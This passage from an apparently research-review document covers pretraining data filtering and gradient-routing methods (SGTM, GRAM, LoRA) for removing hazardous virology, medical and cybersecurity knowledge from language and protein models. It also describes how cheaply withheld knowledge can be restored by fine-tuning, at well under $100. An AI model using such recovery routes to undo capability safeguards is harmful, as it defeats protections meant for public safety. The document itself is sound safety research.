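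Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which the researchers had used a language model to extract from papers on the hazardous topics. The second used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

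Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original exam, so the researchers used two harder versions. One left out every question that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. The other hid the choices and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both. The table also shows scores on MMLU, the general exam.

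| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | Threat exam, choices shown | Threat exam, choices hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

The filtered models lost 84% to 100% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but only 42% to 50% when they were shown. A model that sees the choices can rule some out using general biology or test-taking tricks, so the version with visible choices probably measures more of the shared skills.

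Another experiment by the researchers suggests that such tricks matter. They trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the hazardous topics, expecting to make the models even less knowledgeable, but the models' scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the exam.

Filtered models also did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The hypothesis predicts this, because the models could still read and use technical biology and lacked only the facts.

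### How precise was the filter?

The keyword stage shows how much vocabulary hazardous and harmless biology share. Its list of terms included "bioinformatics". On a labeled test set, it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but 42% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Those figures imply that it flagged about half of the harmless documents in the set, most of which were general biology papers.

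Adding the classifier returned many documents to the corpus that shared the vocabulary of hazardous biology but not its content, and scores on the threat exam barely changed. With the answer choices shown, the model trained with both the keyword filter and the classifier throughout scored 35.3%, and the one trained with the keyword filter alone scored 35.4%. These documents therefore seem to have contributed little to the exam score. This is some of the best evidence that the remainder is narrow, although it comes from one model per setting.

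Even with the classifier, the filter made obvious mistakes. It removed an article on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. The researchers had deliberately set it to remove too much.

These mistakes did little harm to general knowledge. The filtered models scored 0.1 to 1.7 points below the ordinary model on MMLU, and averaged 55.5 to 57.9 across four general tests, compared with 56.1 for the ordinary model. But MMLU is a poor test of damage to harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues count only four of its 57 subjects as biology or close to it. If every subject counted equally, a 10-point drop in all four would lower the average by 0.7 points. The researchers' claim that filtering caused no overall loss is about abilities outside biology. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that hazardous biology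 can be separated from general knowledge than that it can be separated from the rest of biology.

A narrower filter would test that second kind of separation better. The researchers applied a much stricter standard for removal to one model's pretraining data, filtering out only 0.94% of the documents, but they left that model out of their main tests.

Other developers have had mixed results. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford say that study and *Deep Ignorance* show that filtering whole documents can be highly effective. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the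 filter, which developers rarely publish.

Successful filtering shows that a model learns hazardous facts from a separable part of the text, but not that an unfiltered model stores those facts in separate units. A model could learn a fact from a single paper and spread it over neurons it also uses for the rest of biology.

### Removing medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford's experiments show how finely a subject can be mixed into other text. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, filtering out medicine while trying to keep biology. For one set of models, they removed whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical. For another, they targeted only the medical tokens, either replacing them with a placeholder or leaving them in place but not training the model to predict them.

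They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which compares the compute used to train a filtered model with the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder produced a slowdown of over 7,000 times, meaning that an ordinary model could predict medical text equally well with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents produced a slowdown of only about 30 times.

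The difference in loss is much smaller than these numbers suggest. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a huge reduction in compute. If loss follows a power law,

L = A / C^b, so log(L_filtered / L_full) = b × log(slowdown)

where C is compute and A and b are constants. The logarithm of 7,000 is about 2.6 times the logarithm of 30. Measured by the logarithm of the loss, token filtering therefore had about 2.6 times the effect of document filtering, not 230 times.

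That is still a large gap, and the most likely reason is that much medical text appears on pages about other subjects. Suppose medical text makes up 5% of a corpus of 36 billion tokens, roughly the compute-optimal amount for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and a fifth of that medical text appears in passing on pages about farming, sports or history. A perfect document filter would leave those 360 million tokens in the corpus, while a perfect token filter would remove them. If all medical text were on medical pages, both filters would remove the same medical text, and the slowdowns should be similar.

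Two other differences could contribute to the gap. The classifiers for tokens and documents may not have been equally accurate. Token filtering also means a model isn't trained to predict medical words, so it may give them a low probability even where it could have inferred them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this biases loss in favor of one form of token filtering, so they also tested their largest models on questions.

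The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but their performance in biology, other sciences and the humanities did not drop noticeably. When the token-filtered models answered common health questions in their own words, they were correct about a tenth as often as the ordinary model. Document filtering had a weaker effect. These results suggest that filtering did more than make the models less likely to use medical words.

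The researchers also trained models with 521 million parameters on text from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical text, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did. A document filter discards the ordinary biology in a medical document along with the medicine.

When topics are finely mixed within documents, any method that assigns whole documents to parts of a model has trouble separating them. If a developer trained one expert on medical pages, the other experts would still learn medicine from passages scattered through their own pages. Mixing is less of an obstacle to specialization in individual neurons, which could respond to medical words wherever they appear.

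Medicine is probably easier to separate from biology than hazardous virology is from the rest of virology, because medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary of drugs, symptoms and procedures. A dangerous virology experiment may differ from a harmless one only in its purpose or in a few details, and a token classifier would have to detect those details to remove them.

### Models of proteins and genomes

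Models trained on biological sequences predict parts of proteins or DNA much as language models predict words. The labeling problem is much smaller for these models because databases record which organism each sequence came from.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a full protein database and others on versions with different sets of viral proteins removed. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any other proteins that closely resembled them.

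At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats. At every size, it changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 nats. Viral knowledge therefore added very little to these models' ability to predict non-viral proteins.

The reverse was not true, because the models learned a good deal about viruses from other proteins. The filtered models were trained without viral proteins. The researchers had each model predict which mutations would impair a protein, then compared its ranking of the mutations with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the correlation between the rankings and the measurements improved from the smallest models to the largest.

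| Proteins tested | Improvement, full data | Improvement, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models achieved 36% of the ordinary models' improvement on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and they can only have learned this from non-viral sequences. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much of this ability relies on knowledge shared between viral and non-viral proteins.

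At the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of viral protein stability less than predictions of how well the virus would function. This makes sense because the same physical forces hold all proteins together, while viral function depends more on features particular to viruses.

The effect was also uneven across viruses. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in viral loss at 3 billion parameters. They were also the family that the ordinary models predicted best. For some other families, filtering barely reduced the model's ability to predict mutations. A filter can't remove knowledge that the ordinary model never acquired, so these small reductions don't show that knowledge of those families is mostly shared.

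### Missing or only hidden?

Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance by training the filtered models on the sequences they had withheld. Even for the largest model, this cost about $80 in computing time. Pretraining that model on 315 billion tokens would take about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, less than 0.5% of that.

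Fast recovery could mean that the model had kept the knowledge all along, or that it had most of the skills needed to learn the material quickly. The second explanation fits better here because the researchers supplied the missing sequences. Similarly, a biologist who has never studied a particular virus can learn about it faster than a beginner.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this more directly with Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter genome model. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues briefly trained the model on some of these viruses to recover the missing knowledge, and tested it on others.

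When the held-back virus was a different species in the same genus, the model could predict it as well as harmless DNA from its original training data after 50 training steps. Predicting a virus from a different genus in the same family was much harder. In one family, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another, it did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps.

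Some of the withheld knowledge applies to a whole group of closely related viruses, so filtering out data on one species but keeping data on its relatives withholds little. But a model can learn knowledge specific to one genus only from data on that genus.

Wei and colleagues also argue that some of the excluded ability was already present in Evo 2's internal activity. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained without such filtering. But the researchers trained the probes on 5,600 measured mutations and tested them on others from the same experiments. The probes' success shows that Evo 2 represented DNA in a way that made these effects easy to learn. It is weaker evidence that Evo 2 had already learned them, because the probes also learned from the laboratory measurements.

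Their comparison model was a protein model with a different design, so its performance doesn't show what an unfiltered Evo 2 could have done. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for proteins using matched models and found a loss of ability that grew with model size.

### Where does the ability to write exploits come from?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that withholding text works best against abilities that depend on precise facts, which would explain why their filter worked while earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had disappointing results. A model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request, so in the terms of the two-part hypothesis, such behavior has almost no remainder to withhold.

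Writing an exploit probably falls somewhere in between. It means finding a case in which a program does something its author did not intend, then bringing that case about. Finding the case is close to ordinary debugging, which requires reading unfamiliar code, tracking how values change and noticing where the code departs from its purpose. Bringing it about takes planning and repeated testing, which programmers also do every day. Security specialists know more about common flaws and software's defenses against them, but the people who fix the flaws need that knowledge too.

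A model may also be able to replace missing security knowledge more easily than missing biology knowledge. Facts about viruses often come from experiments, and a model that wasn't trained on the results can't derive them with confidence. Testing a guess about a virus also requires a laboratory. A program's behavior follows from its code, which the model can read, and if the model can also run the program, it can test a guess in seconds.

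These arguments suggest that a model's cyber abilities come mostly from general training in programming and reasoning. That training is broad, and in Hamidieh and colleagues' comparison of open models, programming scores were more strongly associated with mathematics text than with code.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies a form of gradient routing but also compares it with ordinary models trained on filtered data. The general part of the corpus contained web pages, code and scientific papers. The researchers selectively withheld four specialized subjects: virology, nuclear physics, the programming language Lisp, and cybersecurity, which they represented with papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. For an 800-million-parameter model, each subject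 made up about 40 million of 16 billion tokens.

Roland and colleagues measured the result as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would be enough to match the filtered model's loss, which is the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the filtered models retained only virology out of the four subjects. As the models grew, the fraction fell for the other three subjects, while the filtered models remained about as good as the ordinary ones on general text and virology.

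The researchers suspect that most of what a small model learns about any subject is the general structure of language, which it can also learn from other text. They think a larger model has already learned that structure, so a larger share of what it goes on to learn about a subject is specific to that subject.

This shows that cybersecurity papers contain something a model doesn't learn from code and general papers, but we can infer little from it about exploits. Loss on a research paper depends on terminology, citations and the names of earlier methods. A model might predict all of these badly and still be able to find a flaw in a program. The scaling results also average cybersecurity with nuclear physics and Lisp, so they don't show whether cybersecurity behaved differently from the other two.

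A direct test would train two models on the same code, leave all text about security out of one model's training data, and compare how well the two find and exploit flaws. If the filtered model did nearly as well, the ability would consist almost entirely of skills shared with ordinary programming, and deleting the units behind it would ruin the model for that work too. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as a case where it remains unclear whether filtering can remove the harmful ability and leave the useful one.

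### Can a model rebuild what was withheld?

Even a perfect filter would fail if the model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from harmless parts. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open problem, citing research in which language models combined information from several training documents to infer general facts that no single document stated. A developer who removed every description of a dangerous method might still leave all the ordinary findings from which an expert could derive it.

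About a third of the protein models' improvement on viral mutations came from harmless data, so such data can supply part of a withheld ability. But the improvement was in statistical prediction across many proteins, which is different from deriving a particular dangerous method.

Other evidence suggests that the models tested so far rebuild little of the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at or near the level of guessing when the answer choices were hidden, despite training on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores on the threat exam. Other models were treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text. The same Wikipedia training quickly restored their scores, because the treatment had only suppressed the knowledge.

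The filtered models also resisted training on hazardous material itself. Most of their scores on the threat exam stayed well below the ordinary model's through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. No earlier method had shown as much resistance, but the protection is still limited. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack of this size would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the papers.

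Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and ordinary models widens as models grow. This also counts against the idea that models reconstruct withheld knowledge, because the gap should shrink if larger models were much better at it. The three studies used different data and removed different subjects, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence about models of the sizes they tested.

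The widening gap between filtered and ordinary models is weaker evidence about the most capable models. The largest model in the three studies had 5 billion parameters, and most of the tests measured how well a model predicted text or answered a question immediately. None of the tests let a filtered model reason through a problem over many steps. A widening gap is also compatible with filtered models rebuilding some of the removed knowledge, because it shows only that they improve more slowly than ordinary ones. The filtered protein models, for example, still got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew.

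A model connected to a search engine may not need to rebuild the hazardous knowledge filtered out of its training data, because it can look up any fact available online. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use hazardous information as soon as it appeared in their prompt. They suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could take advantage of this by training a single model without the hazardous facts and letting only trusted users connect it to a database that contains them.

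## How much intervention does it take to make units specialize?

A developer can use gradient routing to control which weights learn from hazardous text, instead of filtering the text out. Experiments with such methods show how much intervention it takes for gradient descent to separate two subjects, and therefore what ordinary pretraining lacks.

### Controlling which weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that multiplies the gradients by a mask, which depends on the example. In its simplest form, the change that example x makes to weight w is

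Δw = −η × m(x, w) × ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate and m(x, w) is 1 if w may learn from x and 0 if it may not. Setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary training. Weights that may not learn from an example still help to make the prediction.

One early test used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. When the researchers trained such a network on only 0 to 4 or only 5 to 9, it could also reconstruct the other digits with little error, so the two groups evidently rely on much the same features. The researchers then trained a network on all ten digits, routing 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They also penalized activity, which favors separate neurons in the theory behind the range condition. A decoder trained only on the second half of the numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost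 the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Training can therefore separate digits that would naturally share features, at least in a very small network.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues found that when gradient routing confines labeled text to one part of a model, the model tends to learn related, unlabeled text there too. They call this effect absorption. Without it, gradient routing would work only on labeled text and would have little advantage over filtering. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of the vectors that pass between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

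Their explanation is that routing creates features in the dedicated units that are also useful for related text. When related text appears without a label, those units activate and improve the prediction. This leaves less error, so training does less to make the other units learn the same thing.

The researchers tested this on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as the forget domain. These stories made up 20% of the training data. When only some of them were labeled, deleting the dedicated neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than filtering out the labeled stories did. The model also got worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to how much text had been routed.

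DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert, did not show absorption. Its forest expert was active only for labeled stories, so the other expert had to learn from the unlabeled ones. When any forest stories were unlabeled, deleting the forest expert improved predictions of forest stories. Absorption therefore seems to require the dedicated units to be active on unlabeled text.

In the largest test in the same paper, the researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on papers about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 nats on general web text, because the rest of the model had come to depend on them. The damage became selective only after a little further training on general text. After the researchers also retrained the model on two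 of the hazardous papers, its loss was still 0.18 nats higher than before deletion on that kind of text, compared with 0.03 on general text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

### Training the model to work without the units

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed that dependence with selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 neurons in every layer for the forget domain. The rules differ for three kinds of text:

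| Text | Active during prediction | Allowed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget | Everything | Dedicated units only |
| Labeled as retain | Everything except the dedicated units | General units only |
| Unlabeled | Everything | Everything |

The second rule trains the model to work without the dedicated units. SGTM also masks the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the signal that passes back through the neurons. Masking that signal disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets some general weights learn from the forget text. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the earlier method reached about the same level as a filtered model 20% of the way through its training.

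The researchers first tried to isolate Spanish in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled and measured how much of it leaked into the general units:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens)

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model processed 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the dedicated units, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

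Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Shilov and colleagues see this as a sign that the method may work better in larger models, but 64 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Spanish is also an easy case, since ordinary language models already develop fairly separate neurons for different languages.

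To look for absorption directly, the researchers switched off the masks in a model trained with SGTM and measured how strongly each text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish text would mostly change the dedicated units, and English text would mostly change the general ones. However, the general units would receive updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not test this.

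### Biology in Wikipedia

A harder test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget domain, biology, made up 3.7% of the tokens. An existing classifier gave each article only one topic, so articles on medicine or chemistry could contain unlabeled biology.

The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each model's loss. A negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

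| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, probably because its dedicated units had absorbed some of the biology in other articles. The removal also withstood retraining about as well as the strict filter's. The compute penalty on general knowledge was small (Shilov and colleagues report both 5% and 6%). The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they used the saved compute to train on more general text.

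The damage was much greater for neighboring subjects, at 38%. In a damage matrix, the row for the biology units has a large entry for biology, a small one for general knowledge and a substantial one for the sciences close to biology. A developer who wanted to isolate hazardous virology would care most about the damage to those neighboring sciences.

Even before anyone deleted the dedicated units, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model would with 85% less compute. So the experiment mostly prevented the model from learning biology, rather than moving full knowledge of it into separate units.

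A less strict version had 256 dedicated neurons per layer and let biology text update the word embeddings and some of the general MLP weights. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. This is closer to what a developer would want from a model with removable knowledge. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from letting shared weights learn from biology and how much from the additional neurons.

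### How strict do the masks have to be?

Roland and colleagues, whose filtered models provided evidence about cybersecurity in the previous section, designed a method that allows this strictness to be adjusted. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large general MLP, which is always active, and a small extra MLP for each special domain. For an input h, the output is

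y = E_general(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where Eᵢ is the module for domain i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Text from a special domain activates the general MLP and the matching module. The module always learns from it, but the general weights, including the attention heads, learn from only a chosen share of these batches. General text always updates the general weights. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is active for general text too, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.

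In most of the experiments, training updated the general weights on 30% or 50% of the special-domain text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, instead describes these weights as frozen whenever the model trains on such text.

The results are compute ratios, the measure the researchers also used for their filtered models. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. GRAM should therefore score near 1 on everything it keeps and as low as possible on what it removes.

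Roland and colleagues varied the masks in models with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories each labeled with one of 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules. The last column shows the results after a little retraining on the removed topics.

| Special-topic text that updates the general weights | Other topics | Special topics, module on | Special topics, module off | After retraining |
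|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtered models, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Letting the general weights learn from everything made the model better at every kind of story, but the model also kept much more of what it had learned about a topic after the researchers switched off that topic's module. With a little retraining, it was almost as good at the removed topics as an ordinary model. Masking about 70% of the updates was enough to match filtering.

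Even without masks, switching a topic's module on raised the score from 0.89 to 1.04. That gap of 0.15 is not much smaller than the 0.19 with the strictest masks, so having some neurons that are active mainly for one topic seems to produce a fair amount of specialization by itself. NULLs, the models with removable sources described earlier, rely on the same effect and don't stop shared neurons from learning.

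The filtered models also scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen. Predicting a story about aliens evidently requires mostly the same knowledge as predicting any other children's story, so a module had little to learn that was specific to its topic.

Another experiment varied how often a random module was active during training on general stories. When a module was never active for these stories, the model scored 0.98 on them with every module off, but 0.87 with one on. When a module was always active, the general weights came to rely on the modules, and the score with every module off fell to 0.79. Ordinary pretraining resembles the second case because every neuron is present for every text, so it doesn't train a dense model to work without a group of neurons.

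### Virology, cybersecurity and two other domains

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues gave a module to each of the four domains in their filtering comparison: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which stood in for specialist code. The models again had 800 million parameters and were trained on about 40 million tokens from each domain. Each module was a tenth as wide as the general MLP. Half of the batches from these domains updated the general weights.

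With a module off, the model did about as poorly in that domain as one trained without the domain's text, and it was about as resistant to retraining. With the virology module on, it scored about 0.98 on virology. General performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. A single training run therefore replaced five filtered models. The four modules could also be turned on in any combination, giving 16 configurations, and turning on all four left the virology score unchanged.

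The researchers switched off a module and checked which words in a few example sentences became harder to predict. With the virology module off, these included "latency" and "viral", while function words and general vocabulary were almost unaffected. This would be expected if the module held specialized knowledge and the general weights held the grammar, but a few chosen sentences can only illustrate the pattern.

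### Adding the knowledge afterwards

The researchers also compared GRAM with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which doesn't mix the special domains into pretraining at all. They first trained a model on general text only, then froze it and trained a small add-on for each domain. LoRA adds to a weight matrix W the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, and B has 128 columns, then B and A together contain about 1 million numbers, while W contains about 10 million. Removing the add-on restores W exactly.

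LoRA did about as well as GRAM and filtering in the main test, scoring about 0.95 on virology with the add-on in place. Because the general weights could not change, this is strong evidence that a model can learn what is specific to such a domain on top of features it learned elsewhere. Roland and colleagues warn that the small amount of special-domain text favored LoRA, which may lack the capacity to absorb more. LoRA also got worse in every domain when several add-ons were active together.

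In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers swapped the components, using LoRA add-ons as GRAM's modules and small MLPs as the add-ons trained afterwards. This made little difference. The results depended mainly on which text updated which weights, and when.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half of the text had no labels. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled half as general text, while GRAM ran every module on it and updated all the weights. In models with 400 million parameters, the ratio on the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. GRAM's general score was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but did not examine the mechanism.

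However, the missing labels were random. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as descriptions of a dangerous technique in unusual terms. The labeled examples might not resemble that text closely enough for the right module to absorb it.

### Larger models

GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at all seven sizes Roland and colleagues tested, so their ratios on the removed domains also fell as models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's score on virology, the one special domain the researchers kept, was unusually high at 5 billion parameters. They attributed this to a change in how they combined batches.

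A falling ratio doesn't mean that larger models know less about what was removed. Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms they are still better at it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that loss falls with training compute C as 1/C^0.1:

| | Loss of ordinary model | Loss with domain removed | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.72 |
| Large model | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.45 |

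Removal looks more effective in the large model because the ordinary version outperforms the version without the domain by a wider margin. But the large model without the domain still predicts it better than the small model trained on it. If a task becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, a large enough model might reach that level despite the removal.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied gradient routing to larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Those experiments concern behavior learned after pretraining, so they provide little evidence about where models store knowledge during pretraining.

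### Separable, but not separated

The success of small modules suggests that the specific part of a domain can be separated from the skills it shares with everything else. It is weaker evidence that this part is small, because the modules were small only in comparison with the rest of the model. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model had 49 million parameters. At the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that earlier experiments measured, it could hold roughly 100 to 180 million bits. Its 40 million tokens of text, at about 3 bits each, contain 120 million bits, which is within that range, though in practice a model stores much less from text it sees only a few times.

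SGTM's dedicated units had far fewer parameters, by a rough count 4 million for 137 million tokens of biology. This may be one reason the model learned biology so badly. A developer who wants a model to do well in a domain, and to be able to remove that domain later, probably has to dedicate plenty of parameters to it.

These methods rely on labels and masks, which suggests that the data alone don't separate these domains. That is only an inference from how the researchers chose to work. A direct test would look for virology neurons in an ordinary model trained on the same text and delete them, but the main comparisons in these studies don't include this test. EMO, a mixture-of-experts model that chooses experts by document, also shows that broad topics can separate without subject labels. Varying the intervention gives better evidence. In the story models, weaker masks left more of a topic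 in the general weights, which suggests that an ordinary model, with no masks, would leave even more there.

Both readings could be right. GRAM's general performance was close to the ordinary model's, so an arrangement with separate units for virology seems to be about as good at predicting text as one without. Gradient descent would then have little tendency either to produce that arrangement or to avoid it. Labeling some of the text shifts training toward it, and absorption helps to maintain it. If so, a fairly weak intervention might be enough. These experiments used labeled text throughout training, so they don't show whether the separation would last if the labels stopped early.

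These results concern only how well models predict text, and, as with the cybersecurity papers, a model with a high loss may still have a dangerous ability. The virology module also covered the whole subject, whereas a developer would want to remove only the hazardous part. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and acknowledges that some knowledge may be too entangled for any method to separate cleanly.

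Absorption could make that narrower separation harder. It is useful when it moves unlabeled hazardous text into the hazardous module, but the same process drew "Oregon" and "Texas" toward the place reserved for "California". A module for dangerous virology might also absorb harmless virology that resembles it, and deleting the module would then remove both. Labeling more of the harmless text would help prevent this, but only if someone can tell it apart from the dangerous text.
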